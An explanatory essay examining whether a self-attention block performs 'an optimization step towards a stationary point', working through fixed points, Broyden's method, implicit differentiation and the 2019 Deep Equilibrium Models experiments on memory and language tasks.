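# Deep equilibrium models and self-attention as a step towards a fixed point

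## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

A deep equilibrium model is a neural network whose output is a fixed point, meaning that another pass through its single block of layers would leave the output unchanged. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, introduced the design and built one version of it from self-attention, the central operation of the transformer architecture behind most current language models. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, summarized that work in one sentence, crediting it with showing that a single self-attention block can learn to perform "an optimization step towards finding a stationary point", a point they described as "representing the solution to the task".

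The sentence comes from a discussion of related work. In the paper's experiments, Lu and colleagues took GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text, and froze its self-attention and feedforward layers. They retrained only the input and output layers, the position embeddings and the normalisation parameters, which made up about 0.086% of the network for one image task. They then tested the model on bit strings, nested list operations, small images and proteins. The frozen model scored 38.4% on the list operations and 12.7% on predicting protein folds, compared with 38% and 9% for a transformer trained in full. None of these tests measures whether a hidden state approaches a fixed point, or whether any objective decreases along the way.

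The main result of that paper has not held up well either. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) traced it to the use of one learning rate, 0.001, for nearly every task. When Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, networks trained in full beat the frozen ones on all four tasks they reran, scoring 77.8% against 66.3% on the image benchmark CIFAR-10. Pretraining on language still helped, since a frozen pretrained network always beat a frozen random one. Neither group tested the remark about equilibrium models, so the correction does not affect it. Any support for the remark must come from the 2019 paper and later work on the same question.

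### What an attention block computes

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token i by a vector zᵢ, a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer and 768 in the smallest GPT-2. All these vectors together make up the hidden state, written z. The attention layer is the part of the network that moves information from one token's vector to another's. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it the form still in use. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value:

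qᵢ = W_Q zᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K zᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V zᵢ

The dot product of the query of token i with the key of token j is a single number, large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the layer returns the weighted average of the values:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The weights are positive and add up to one. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. With scores of 10 and 0, the average is almost a copy of the first token's value. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. They also ran eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joined the outputs. In GPT-2, a token's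 average includes only itself and the tokens before it.

An attention block is this layer together with the parts around it. A skip connection adds the layer's input back to its output. Layer normalisation takes each token's vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Then comes a feedforward layer, which treats every token separately:

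FFN(z) = W₂ max(0, W₁ z + b₁) + b₂

In the original transformer, the feed-forward layer widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then narrows it back to 512. A second skip connection and a second normalisation complete the block. GPT-2 normalises before each layer instead of after it, and replaces the maximum in the feed-forward layer with a smoother function.

A self-attention block adds a feedforward layer and two normalisations to the self-attention layer, so a result about the layer alone does not necessarily hold for the block. The difference is easy to miss. Lu and colleagues write "block" when citing the equilibrium paper and "layer" in the next sentence, when citing an interpretation of attention as a gradient step in a Hopfield network, a model of associative memory.

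The block returns one vector per token, each of the same length as the one that went in, so its output can serve as its next input. Ordinary transformers make no use of this. The original encoder has six blocks and the smallest GPT-2 has twelve, each with its own parameters. Bai and colleagues worked instead with networks that have two further properties. Weight tying means using the same parameters at every layer, so that depth becomes the repeated application of one function f. Input injection means feeding the original input x into the block at every pass:

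z ← f(z; x)

In the transformer version of the deep equilibrium model, every iteration uses a linear transformation of the input x to compute the queries, keys and values. The iteration starts from z = 0, so without this injection x would never enter the computation. More generally, if a model's iteration ends at the same point wherever it starts, the output can depend on the input only if the iterated map includes the input.

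Frozen GPT-2 has neither property, because its twelve blocks have different weights and the input enters only once, before the first block. Even a firm result about equilibrium models would therefore need a further argument to apply to the network Lu and colleagues studied. Such a result would be more relevant to looped language models, which run the same group of layers several times. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* that whether such models should learn fixed points "remains contested".

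### Fixed points and stationary points

A fixed point of the block is a state z* that the block returns unchanged:

f(z*; x) = z*

A simple example is f(z; x) = z/2 + x, where z and x are single numbers. With x = 3 and a start at 0, applying f repeatedly gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6, which is the fixed point because 6/2 + 3 = 6. For any input x, the fixed point is 2x. It can also be found without applying f repeatedly, by defining g(z) = f(z; x) − z and looking for a root of g, a value of z at which g is zero. Here g(z) = x − z/2, so the root is z = 2x. The equation for a real attention block can't be solved by algebra like this, but a numerical root-finder can be used instead. The size of g(z), called the fixed-point error, measures how far a state is from solving the equation.

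A map can have no fixed points, exactly one, or many. Combettes and Pesquet (2020), in *Fixed Point Strategies in Data Science*, give three examples: a shift by a non-zero vector has none, a reversal of sign has one, and the identity map, which leaves every point unchanged, has infinitely many. All three maps preserve distances, so that property doesn't determine how many fixed points a map has. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) states that deep equilibrium models also have no general guarantee that a fixed point exists or is unique.

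A stationary point needs an extra ingredient, an objective. This is a function E that assigns a single number to every state. Its gradient ∇E(z) is the vector of its partial derivatives, and points in the direction in which E rises fastest. A stationary point is one where ∇E(z) = 0. It may be a minimum, but it may equally be a maximum or a saddle: E(u, v) = u² − v² is stationary at the origin, from which it rises along one axis and falls along the other. A gradient step moves the state against the gradient,

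z ← z − η ∇E(z)

where the positive number η is the step size, or learning rate.

The fixed points of this update are exactly the stationary points of E, since the state stays the same only when the gradient is zero. A map can be a gradient step even if nobody wrote it as one, and the example above is such a map. If E(z) = ½(z − 2x)², whose gradient is z − 2x, and η = ½, then the gradient step is z − ½(z − 2x), which is z/2 + x again. When z is a single number, any continuous f can be written as a gradient step, because integrating z − f(z) gives an objective. Intuition built on one-dimensional pictures can therefore be misleading in higher dimensions.

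With two numbers it can fail. Let f turn the plane by a quarter circle, f(u, v) = (−v, u). The origin is its only fixed point. Suppose that f were a gradient step on some objective E with learning rate η. Subtracting the output from the input and dividing by η would give

∂E/∂u = (u + v)/η,  ∂E/∂v = (v − u)/η

Differentiating the first expression with respect to v gives 1/η, and differentiating the second with respect to u gives −1/η. These mixed derivatives would have to be equal for a smooth function, so no such E exists. The map alone determines where its fixed point lies, but we can't look for a stationary point without also specifying an objective.

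The calculation is an instance of a general test. *On Modelling and Complete Solutions to General Fixpoint Problems in Multi-Scale Systems* (2018) explains that if a map F is the gradient of some function P, solving z = F(z) is equivalent to finding a stationary point. A suitable objective is E(z) = ½‖z‖² − P(z). Its gradient is z − F(z), so one pass through F is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1. For a smooth F on the whole space, such a P exists only when the matrix of partial derivatives of F is symmetric, meaning that output i responds to input j just as output j responds to input i. There is no evident reason for an attention layer with unrelated query, key and value matrices to meet this condition.

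Other repeated networks run into the same difficulty. Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, studied networks that alternate linear maps with activation functions and repeat one group of layers indefinitely. They showed that applying many common activations, including the max(0, ·) of the feedforward layer, amounts to solving a small minimisation problem. Under suitable conditions the whole network converges, but its limit solves a variational inequality (a more general kind of equilibrium condition), which in general does not come from minimising anything. Their theorem does not cover the attention block as such, but it shows that convergence alone does not imply that a network is minimising something.

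Part of the difficulty is that "stationary" has more than one meaning. People who study dynamical systems also call a state stationary when it has stopped changing, and Huang and colleagues use this sense when they count "approximately stationary states" among their fixed points. If Lu and colleagues meant only this, their stationary point is a fixed point under another name. But they described an optimisation step, under the heading "Self-attention layers as optimization steps", and such a step requires an objective to optimise.

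### Five readings of the claim

The remark can mean at least five different things:

1. The block defines a fixed-point problem.
2. Each pass moves the state nearer the fixed point.
3. Each pass lowers a stated objective.
4. A single pass lands close to the stationary point.
5. That point encodes the answer to the task.

They form a natural sequence, and it is tempting to slide down it. None of them implies the next.

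Applying a map repeatedly may not bring a point any closer to the map's fixed point. The quarter turn, for example, takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) and then back to (1, 0), staying at distance 1 from the fixed point throughout. Bai and colleagues saw similar behaviour with attention, where deep stacks of a weight-tied transformer oscillated around a fixed point that a numerical solver could find much more easily.

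The map f(u, v) = (−v/2, u/2) makes the same quarter turn but also halves the distance to the origin, so each pass moves the state nearer the fixed point. The mixed derivatives still disagree, so the pass is still not a gradient step on any function. The squared distance to the fixed point does fall at every pass and could be called an objective, but in general nobody can write it down without already knowing the fixed point. The squared fixed-point error, ‖f(z; x) − z‖², avoids that problem, but it only restates the equation f(z; x) = z, and it need not fall. For example, if the fixed point is 0 and f sends 1 to 0.9 and 0.9 to −0.8, both passes move nearer to 0, but the error before squaring rises from 0.1 to 1.7.

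The word "stated" in reading 3 excludes such substitutes, because it requires an explicit formula in the hidden state, the input and the weights, with content of its own. Such formulas exist for some forms of attention. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (2022) constructs an energy that a softmax attention update never raises and leaves unchanged only at a stationary point. *YuriiFormer* (2026) treats attention and feedforward layers as gradient-based updates of two separate energies, one for interactions between tokens and one for each token by itself. How closely the update in such a construction matches a trained model's block has to be checked case by case.

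An update can also lower an objective while making little progress towards its minimum. On E(z) = ½z², a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves z from 100 to 99. Every step lowers E, but it takes 69 steps to cover half the distance to the minimum. To land close in a single step, the update has to be both large and accurate. Equilibrium models do not learn to do this automatically. *Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) describes extra training that teaches a model to map intermediate states directly to the equilibrium, so that a few steps suffice where an iterative solver would need more.

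Finally, a pass can land exactly on a useless stationary point. Let E(z) = ½‖z − c‖², where c is a constant vector unrelated to the question. With a learning rate of 1, one gradient step reaches c from any starting point, for every input. Training connects the fixed point to the task. Bai and colleagues convert the fixed point z* into a prediction, compare it with the correct output, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. This procedure requires a fixed point and a way to differentiate through it, but the passes need not lower any objective on the hidden state. An equilibrium can therefore encode the answer (the core of reading 5) even where readings 3 and 4 fail.

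The sentence by Lu and colleagues makes several of the claims in this list. "Towards" implies progress, as in reading 2. "Optimization step" and "stationary point" belong to reading 3, and the phrase about the solution to the task belongs to reading 5. The sentence doesn't make the claim in reading 4, because "single" refers to the number of blocks, not passes, but someone reading quickly could easily think it does.

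The 2019 paper argues in terms of equilibria, fixed points and roots. The one scalar function in it that depends on the hidden state is the training loss, and z* is generally not a stationary point of that loss. The forward pass solves f(z; x) = z without access to the correct output, and the gradient of the loss with respect to z* is usually nonzero. Training depends on this gradient being nonzero, because Bai and colleagues use it to compute the change to the weights.

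## How a deep equilibrium model works and what the 2019 experiments found

By 2019 several groups had found that a network with the same weights at every layer could compete with networks that had different weights at each layer. Bai and colleagues asked what such a network computes as the number of layers grows without limit, and whether they could compute that limit directly instead of running the layers.

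### From repeated passes to an equation

The ordinary version of the network starts from a hidden state of zeros and applies one block f a fixed number of times, L:

z₀ = 0,  zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ; x),  i = 0, …, L − 1

An output layer then turns the last state into a prediction. The designer has to choose L in advance, and memory limits how large it can be, since standard training stores the intermediate results of every pass. When Bai and colleagues ran trained networks of this kind to great depth, later passes tended to change the state less and less, although attention proved to be a partial exception. If the states approach a limit z*, and f is continuous, then both sides of the update approach that limit:

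z* = f(z*; x)

The equation no longer includes the number of passes or the starting state. A deep equilibrium model defines its output by this equation and leaves open how to solve it.

The change of definition matters because a fixed point can exist even when repeated passes do not converge to it. Kawaguchi (2021), in *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning*, notes that for a general deep equilibrium model the passes may have no limit.

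Take the earlier block f(z; x) = 0.5z + x, now with x = 1. Its passes give 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, and the equation to solve is

g(z) = f(z; x) − z = 1 − 0.5z = 0

which again gives z = 2. For an attention block a numerical method has to search for the root.

### Broyden's method

A good root-finder needs information about how g responds to changes in z. Newton's method gets this from the Jacobian J_g, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output of g with respect to every input. Adding a small correction δ to the current state z changes g(z) to roughly g(z) + J_g δ. Setting this to zero and solving for δ gives the Newton step, δ = −J_g⁻¹ g(z).

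For an attention block, the matrix is too large to handle this way. In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) give the Jacobian's size in their language experiments as about 110,000 rows and columns per sequence. Newton's method would have to compute all 12 billion entries and invert the matrix at every step.

The 2019 model uses a cheaper method, which Broyden (1965), in *A class of methods for solving nonlinear simultaneous equations*, introduced. It keeps a running estimate B of the inverse Jacobian and corrects this estimate after each step. If the last step changed the state by Δz and the function by Δg, the corrected estimate has to satisfy

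B Δg = Δz

This is the secant equation, which NEOS Guide's *Broyden’s Method* gives in the equivalent form for the Jacobian itself. Many matrices satisfy it. Broyden's method chooses one by adding to the old estimate a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector, so that one iteration consists of two updates:

z ← z − α B g(z)

B ← B + (Δz − B Δg) ΔzᵀB / (ΔzᵀB Δg)

Here α is a step size. Multiplying the new B by Δg makes the denominator cancel and leaves Δz, as the secant equation requires.

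Bai and colleagues start with B = −I, where I is the identity matrix. With α = 1, the first step then gives z + g(z) = f(z), the same result as an ordinary pass through the block. Only later steps differ from applying the block repeatedly.

In the example, z = 0 gives g = 1, so the first step goes to z = 1, where g = 0.5. This step of 1 lowered g by 0.5, so the new estimate is B = 1/(−0.5) = −2. The second step goes from 1 to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is the fixed point. Two plain passes would have reached only 1.5. Broyden's method finishes in two steps here because g is a straight line, so one measurement of its slope is enough. The language models, with 110,000 numbers and a nonlinear block, needed about 30 evaluations of f.

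Each iteration adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to the estimate, so the solver can store B as −I plus a short list of vector pairs. Thirty iterations produce 60 vectors of 110,000 numbers each, or 6.6 million numbers instead of the 12 billion in the full matrix. This is why people call Broyden's estimate a low-rank approximation of the inverse Jacobian.

The solver stops when the fixed-point error ‖g(z)‖ falls below a tolerance ε, or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations. During training, Bai and colleagues set ε to 0.00001 × √T for a sequence of T tokens. The factor √T adjusts for sequence length, because the norm is larger for longer sequences even when the error per token is the same. At test time they relaxed the tolerance a thousandfold, to 0.01 × √T, or about 0.12 for a sequence of 150 tokens. If the solver reaches the iteration limit first, it may return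 only its best estimate so far rather than an equilibrium, a risk that Bai and colleagues discussed in the 2021 paper.

### The gradient at the equilibrium

Training requires the derivative of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights θ. The standard approach, backpropagation, works backwards through every operation of the forward pass, and here that would mean storing and retracing every step of the solver. Implicit differentiation avoids this by differentiating the equation that z* satisfies. Both sides of the fixed-point equation depend on θ, and the right-hand side depends on it twice, directly and through z*:

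dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + J dz*/dθ

where J is the Jacobian of f with respect to z, evaluated at z*. Collecting the terms in dz*/dθ gives

(I − J) dz*/dθ = ∂f/∂θ

and, if I − J is invertible, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss:

dℓ/dθ = (∂ℓ/∂z*) (I − J)⁻¹ (∂f/∂θ)

This derivation does not depend on how the solver found z*. Replacing θ with x in the formula gives the derivative with respect to the input x.

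In the example, J = 0.5 and ∂f/∂x = 1, so the derivative of the fixed point with respect to x is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which matches z* = 2x. A network that stops after two passes outputs 0.5x + x = 1.5x, so its gradient is 1.5. When the series I + J + J² + … converges, it equals (I − J)⁻¹, and each term accounts for the effect of a change in the input through one more pass. Here the full sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and two unrolled passes include only the first two terms.

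The gap can be larger for a weight. If the block is wz + x, with w = 0.5 and x = 1, the fixed point is x/(1 − w), and its derivative with respect to w is x/(1 − w)² = 4. Two unrolled passes from zero give wx + x, whose derivative is 1. Training on two passes would therefore adjust this weight by a very different amount than training on the equilibrium.

The formula contains the inverse of another huge matrix, and again the model never computes it. It is enough to find the row vector u = (∂ℓ/∂z*)(I − J)⁻¹, which solves

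u = uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z*

This is also a fixed-point equation, but a linear one. Standard software can compute the product uJ for any u without writing out J, so Bai and colleagues use Broyden's method again to solve it. They found that this backward problem took far fewer iterations than the forward one. Multiplying u by ∂f/∂θ then takes one ordinary backward pass through a single application of the block.

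This last step saves memory. A conventional network with L layers has to store the intermediate results of all L layers until the backward pass uses them. A deep equilibrium model has to store only z*, the input and the weights of one block, whether the solver took five iterations or fifty. In the talk *Deep neural networks via monotone operators*, Kolter, one of the model's three designers, traces the idea to recurrent backpropagation, a training method from the late 1980s.

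The solver stores a list of vectors, which reduces the memory saving. The model also needs the solver at test time, when a conventional network can discard each layer's results as soon as it has computed the next. The gradient is exact only at an exact fixed point. Bai and colleagues found in 2021 that training their language model with fewer than 20 evaluations of the block per forward pass often failed because the gradients became extremely noisy.

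### The transformer version

Bai and colleagues built two versions of the model. One uses the convolutional block of TrellisNet, an earlier weight-tied network in which each position combines information from a few preceding positions. The other, the DEQ-Transformer, uses self-attention:

x̃ = W_x x

f(z; x) = LN( φ( LN( SelfAttention( W_QKV z + x̃ ) ) ) )

The matrix W_QKV combines the query, key and value matrices, and x̃ is the input injection. SelfAttention has several heads and uses the relative positions of the tokens. LN is layer normalisation, and φ is the feedforward layer with its skip connection.

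The DEQ-Transformer follows the design of Transformer-XL, which processes a long text in segments and lets each token attend to stored hidden states from the previous segment. In the DEQ-Transformer, those stored states are the previous segment's equilibrium. The solver holds them fixed and solves for the current segment's equilibrium, handling all its tokens together.

The normalisations matter more here than in an ordinary transformer. The outer one limits the size of the vectors that a pass can return, so repeated passes can't make the state grow without limit. When Bai and colleagues moved it earlier in the block in 2021, as GPT-2 does, training on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, diverged after about 25,000 steps. Without weight normalisation, which rescales the weight matrices, the solver failed after about 18,000 steps. Whether the model has a usable equilibrium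 therefore depends on the whole block, not just the attention layer.

Bai and colleagues also started training from small random weights. They found that training was faster if they first trained a shallow stack of, say, two passes in the ordinary way and then switched to the equilibrium. They report that the shallow stack alone levelled off at much lower accuracy.

### What one block can represent

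Replacing a stack of different layers with one block looks like a severe restriction. Two theorems in the 2019 paper address this worry.

The first concerns conventional networks in which each layer applies a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function σ. Suppose that such a network has three layers with weights W₀, W₁ and W₂. Build a wider hidden state with three compartments, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and let one pass update them all simultaneously from their old values:

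a₁ ← σ(W₀x + b₀)

a₂ ← σ(W₁a₁ + b₁)

a₃ ← σ(W₂a₂ + b₂)

All three compartments start at zero. The first pass sets a₁ to the correct output of layer one, the second uses a₁ to compute the correct a₂, and the third uses a₂ to compute the correct a₃, which is the output of the original network. A fourth pass changes nothing, so the three compartments together form a fixed point. Every pass uses the same weights and takes x as an input.

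The same construction works for any number of layers, but each added layer makes the hidden state wider. Copying twelve layers of 512 numbers each requires a hidden state of 6,144 numbers. Its weight matrix divides into 144 square blocks, only 11 of which have nonzero entries. Bai and colleagues use the construction only as a proof. Their actual models have dense matrices and learn whatever weights reduce the loss.

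The other theorem concerns stacks of equilibrium models. Suppose that one model finds a fixed point of f given x, and a second model takes the result as its input and finds a fixed point of another block, v. A single model can do the work of both if it solves the two equations together:

w₁ = f(w₁; x),  w₂ = v(w₂; w₁)

In any pair that satisfies both, w₁ is the first model's equilibrium and w₂ is the second's. A single, wider equilibrium model can therefore represent anything that the stacked models can. Kolter points out that these results leave open whether an equilibrium exists, is unique or is stable. They show that suitable weights exist for a wider block, but not that training finds them.

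Kolter's slides summarise the two theorems as "One layer is all you need", which is easy to misread. In practice the "layer" is a whole cell, such as a transformer block, and the model finds that cell's equilibrium. One pass is not enough even in the proof, since in the three-compartment example a single pass from zero computes only the first layer of the original network correctly.

The construction also shows that a state can reach equilibrium without optimising an objective. Compartment a₂ depends on a₁, but a₁ does not depend on a₂, so the matrix of partial derivatives is not symmetric and the pass cannot be a gradient step on any objective. Each pass computes the next layer of an ordinary network, and the state stops changing once the last layer has been computed.

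### Results on memory and language tasks

Copy memory is an artificial test of whether a model can retain information over a long gap. Each sequence starts with ten random digits from 1 to 8, followed by about 400 zeros and a marker, and the model must then reproduce the digits. Bai and colleagues trained on 20,000 such sequences and tested on 2,000. A DEQ-Transformer with 14,000 parameters reached a loss of 0.0000035, compared with 0.000027 for a convolutional network of similar size. Two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, scored 0.0501 and 0.0491. If the loss is the usual average cross-entropy per position, a model that guessed the ten digits at random and got everything else right would score 0.0495, so the recurrent networks had learned practically nothing about the digits.

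The result shows that the equilibrium state can carry specific information across 400 positions. Bai and colleagues did not run an ordinary transformer on the task, so it is unclear whether solving for an equilibrium helped. Attention connects the last tokens directly to the first ones, which alone might explain the advantage over recurrent networks.

The other tests are in language modelling, where a model reads a text and predicts each next word. They measure perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct word. A perplexity of 24 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a corpus with about 888,000 words of training text, the equilibrium version of TrellisNet scored 57.1 and the original 60-layer version scored 57.0. The equilibrium version used 1.2 gigabytes of memory during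 training, compared with 8.5 for the original. Bai and colleagues report no attention model on this corpus, so the result supports the general method but isn't evidence about self-attention.

WikiText-103 is over a hundred times larger and has a vocabulary of more than 260,000 words. Here Bai and colleagues compared both versions with conventional networks of about the same size:

| Model | Parameters outside the word embeddings | Test perplexity | Training memory |
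|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL small, 4 layers | 4.9 million | 35.8 | 4.8 GB |
| Transformer-XL small, 16 layers with shared weights | 4.5 million | 34.9 | 6.8 GB |
| DEQ-Transformer small | 4.5 million | 32.4 | 1.1 GB |
| Transformer-XL medium, 16 layers | 44 million | 24.3 | 8.5 GB |
| DEQ-Transformer medium | 43 million | 24.2 | 2.7 GB |
| Transformer-XL medium, 18 layers, adaptive embeddings | 72 million | 23.6 | 9.0 GB |
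| DEQ-Transformer medium, adaptive embeddings | 70 million | 23.2 | 3.7 GB |
| TrellisNet, 70 layers | 45 million | 29.2 | 24.7 GB |
| DEQ-TrellisNet | 45 million | 29.0 | 3.3 GB |

The medium-sized models are practically tied. Bai and colleagues report one figure per model and no spread across training runs, so a gap of 0.1 is too small to interpret. A tie is still a strong result for a network with a single block, although that block has about as many parameters as all sixteen of Transformer-XL's blocks together, roughly as one would expect from the copying theorem.

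The comparison is cleaner among the small models, where the 16-layer Transformer-XL with shared weights also repeats one block and has the same number of parameters as the DEQ-Transformer. Solving for the equilibrium lowered perplexity from 34.9 to 32.4. Part of this gain may come from additional computation, since the solver can evaluate its block more than sixteen times, and Bai and colleagues did not include a repeated block with an equal number of evaluations. The question is still debated. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that weight-tied networks with a finite number of passes could beat equilibrium models in both accuracy and run time.

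The memory figures are for sequences of 150 tokens in batches of 15, and they exclude the word embeddings. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Bai and colleagues asked how these figures compared with gradient checkpointing, which stores the results of only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In the published version, checkpointing reduces the memory of the 70-layer TrellisNet from 24.7 to 5.2 gigabytes without changing what the network computes. The equilibrium version needs 3.3 gigabytes, so its advantage over checkpointing is much smaller than the reported reduction of up to 88%.

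The drawback is that deep equilibrium models are slower. The DEQ-Transformer took 2.82 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.76 times as long to run. For TrellisNet the ratios were 2.40 and 1.64. The same reviewer objected that the submitted version gave the run-time comparison only in the appendix. The meta-review of the paper by Bai and colleagues recommended acceptance but warned that the slowness might restrict the method's practical use.

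### Oscillation around the fixed point

Two reviewers also raised the possibility that the fixed point might not exist or might be unstable. Bai and colleagues have some evidence on this from trained weight-tied networks. They ran the networks on randomly chosen test sequences of 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens and recorded how much the state changed as they stacked more passes. Both the convolutional network and the transformer tended to settle, but the transformer's values usually ended up fluctuating around a fixed point instead of reaching it. Newton-type solvers could find that point much more easily.

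The researchers saw the same contrast while training the language model. After twelve epochs, or runs through the training text, a deep stack of self-attention passes tended to oscillate, while Broyden's method still converged steadily on the same problem. They report that the solver almost always reached the fixed point for the whole sequence.

A second one-dimensional block shows how this can happen. Let f(z; x) = −z + 4x. With x = 1, its fixed point is 2, because −2 + 4 = 2, but repeated passes starting from zero alternate between 0 and 4 forever. Broyden's method also begins by going from 0 to 4. At these two states g is 4 and −4, so a step of 4 has changed g by −8, and the new estimate is B = 4/(−8) = −0.5. The next step goes from 4 to 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, the fixed point. The solver can correct the overshoot because it compares two outputs, whereas plain repetition uses only the latest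 one.

In many dimensions, the eigenvalues of J play the role of the slope. If all of them are smaller than 1 in absolute value, passes that start close enough to the fixed point converge to it. If any is larger, passes may oscillate or diverge even though the fixed point still exists. Bai and colleagues stress in the 2021 paper that a stronger solver can often still find it. They also argue against always forcing the eigenvalues to stay small, since this might restrict what the model can represent.

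Training appears to make the block's fixed point harder to find. In the 2019 experiments, the number of Broyden iterations grew steadily from epoch to epoch, and Bai and colleagues suggested that the norm of J was rising. In 2021 they reported the same growth in every earlier equilibrium model they knew of, with some models needing more than three times as many iterations by the end of training. They interpret this as a drift towards effectively deeper networks. To counter it, they added a penalty on the size of J to the loss, which reduced the language model's evaluations from 30 to 12 but raised its perplexity from 24.0 to 24.9.

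The two example blocks show why the drift occurs. Both 0.5z + x and −z + 4x have their fixed point at 2x, so an exact solver returns the same state for both, and the output layer makes the same predictions with the same loss. Yet repeated passes through the first block move steadily towards the fixed point, while passes through the second never get any closer. The loss depends on where the equilibrium is, not on how a pass behaves on the way there. Training favours well-behaved passes only because of the solver's limited budget or an explicit penalty like the one added in 2021.

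### Comparison with the later summary

The claim about representing the solution to the task is the best supported of those in the sentence by Lu and colleagues. The DEQ-Transformer's predictions depend on the fixed point z*, and they are about as good as those of a conventional transformer of the same size. This supports reading 5, although z* is a hidden state from which a trained output layer extracts the prediction. Reading 1, that the block defines a fixed-point problem, is true by construction, and in practice the solver nearly always found a solution.

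The phrase "a step towards" is less well supported, because the solver moves the state. At each iteration the block supplies f(z; x), from which the solver computes g(z). The solver then sets the direction and length of the move using an estimate B, which is built from all the previous iterations and is not part of the block. Apart from the first move, which is a plain pass through the block when α = 1, the steps that reliably reached the fixed point were the solver's. When the block acted alone, in the deep stacks, it first brought the state near the fixed point and then tended to circle there. This partly supports reading 2.

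The 2021 results show how far a few passes fall short of the fixed point. When Bai and colleagues stopped the solver after 12 evaluations of a language model's block instead of 30, the model's score worsened from 24.0 to 29.2. Twelve solver steps therefore did not get close enough, and reading 4 would require a single pass to do so. An image model trained with the penalty on J came nearer, with 85.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one evaluation and 93.1% after six, but it used convolutions and no attention.

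The 2019 paper offers no support for reading 3, since it never defines an objective over hidden states. Bai and colleagues mention earlier networks whose prediction is a local minimum of an energy, but those were small models with symmetric weights, and they distinguish their own approach as one that does not depend on any particular type of transformation. The phrase "optimizing this equilibrium" in their conclusion refers to training the weights, which moves the fixed point to a more useful place.

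One of the designers has described an equilibrium model in which every pass really is an optimisation step. In the talk on monotone operators, Kolter considers the block max(0, Wz + Ux + b) with a symmetric matrix W whose eigenvalues are all below 1. One pass through this block is a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 on the objective

E(z) = ½ zᵀ(I − W)z − zᵀ(Ux + b)

followed by setting any negative entries to zero, and its fixed point is the minimum of E among states without negative entries. The example contains no attention, and the proof uses the symmetry of W to write down E. Kolter adds that ordinary training soon violates even a weaker condition on W, which does not require symmetry, and that models built to satisfy that condition perform worse than unrestricted ones.

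## When an attention block has a fixed point and when iteration reaches it

In the 2019 experiments, the solver nearly always found a fixed point of the attention block. Those results don't establish whether a fixed point must exist, whether there can be several, or whether applying the block repeatedly converges to one. The answer to each question depends on a different property of the block.

### Existence

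Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a large class of attention blocks have a fixed point. The theorem applies to any continuous function that maps a closed ball into itself. In one dimension, if a continuous function f maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then f(z) − z is at least zero at z = 0 and at most zero at z = 1, so it must equal zero somewhere in the interval.

The DEQ-Transformer's block meets the condition because it ends in a layer normalisation, which places each token's vector on an ellipsoid that depends only on the learned scale and shift (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, *How Smooth Is Attention?*, 2023). With 512 entries, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, every output vector has length √512, or about 22.6. The block's output therefore lies in the same bounded region for every input state. Continuity could fail only where all entries of a vector are equal, because the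 normalisation would then divide by zero. Standard software avoids this by adding a small constant to the variance, so a fixed point exists for every input and every choice of weights.

The argument does not cover blocks that normalise before each layer, as GPT-2 does. Such a block computes z + h(z), where h is the total contribution of its layers, and nothing keeps the sum within a bounded region. The block has a fixed point only if h(z) = 0 for some state z, and such a state need not exist.

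Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding a fixed point and doesn't limit how many there are. The function tanh(2z) maps the interval from −1 to 1 into itself and has three fixed points, at 0 and at about ±0.96. Iteration converges to about 0.96 from a starting value of 0.1 and to about −0.96 from −0.1. When a block has several fixed points like this, "the fixed point" is defined only once the starting state and solver are specified.

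### Uniqueness and convergence

The contraction theorem, due to Banach, answers both remaining questions at once, but it needs a much stronger assumption. Suppose that for some q below 1 and all states a and b,

‖f(a; x) − f(b; x)‖ ≤ q ‖a − b‖

Then f has exactly one fixed point, and repeated passes reach it from any start. Two fixed points would have to be closer together after a pass, although the pass moves neither of them. After k passes,

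‖z_k − z*‖ ≤ qᵏ ‖z₀ − z*‖ ≤ qᵏ/(1 − q) · ‖z₁ − z₀‖

We can compute the last expression from only q and the length of the first move. If that length is 1 and q is 0.5, ten passes bring the state within 0.002 of the fixed point. With q = 0.99, the same guarantee takes about 1,080 passes.

A related bound converts the fixed-point error, which a solver can measure, into a distance:

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖f(z; x) − z‖ / (1 − q)

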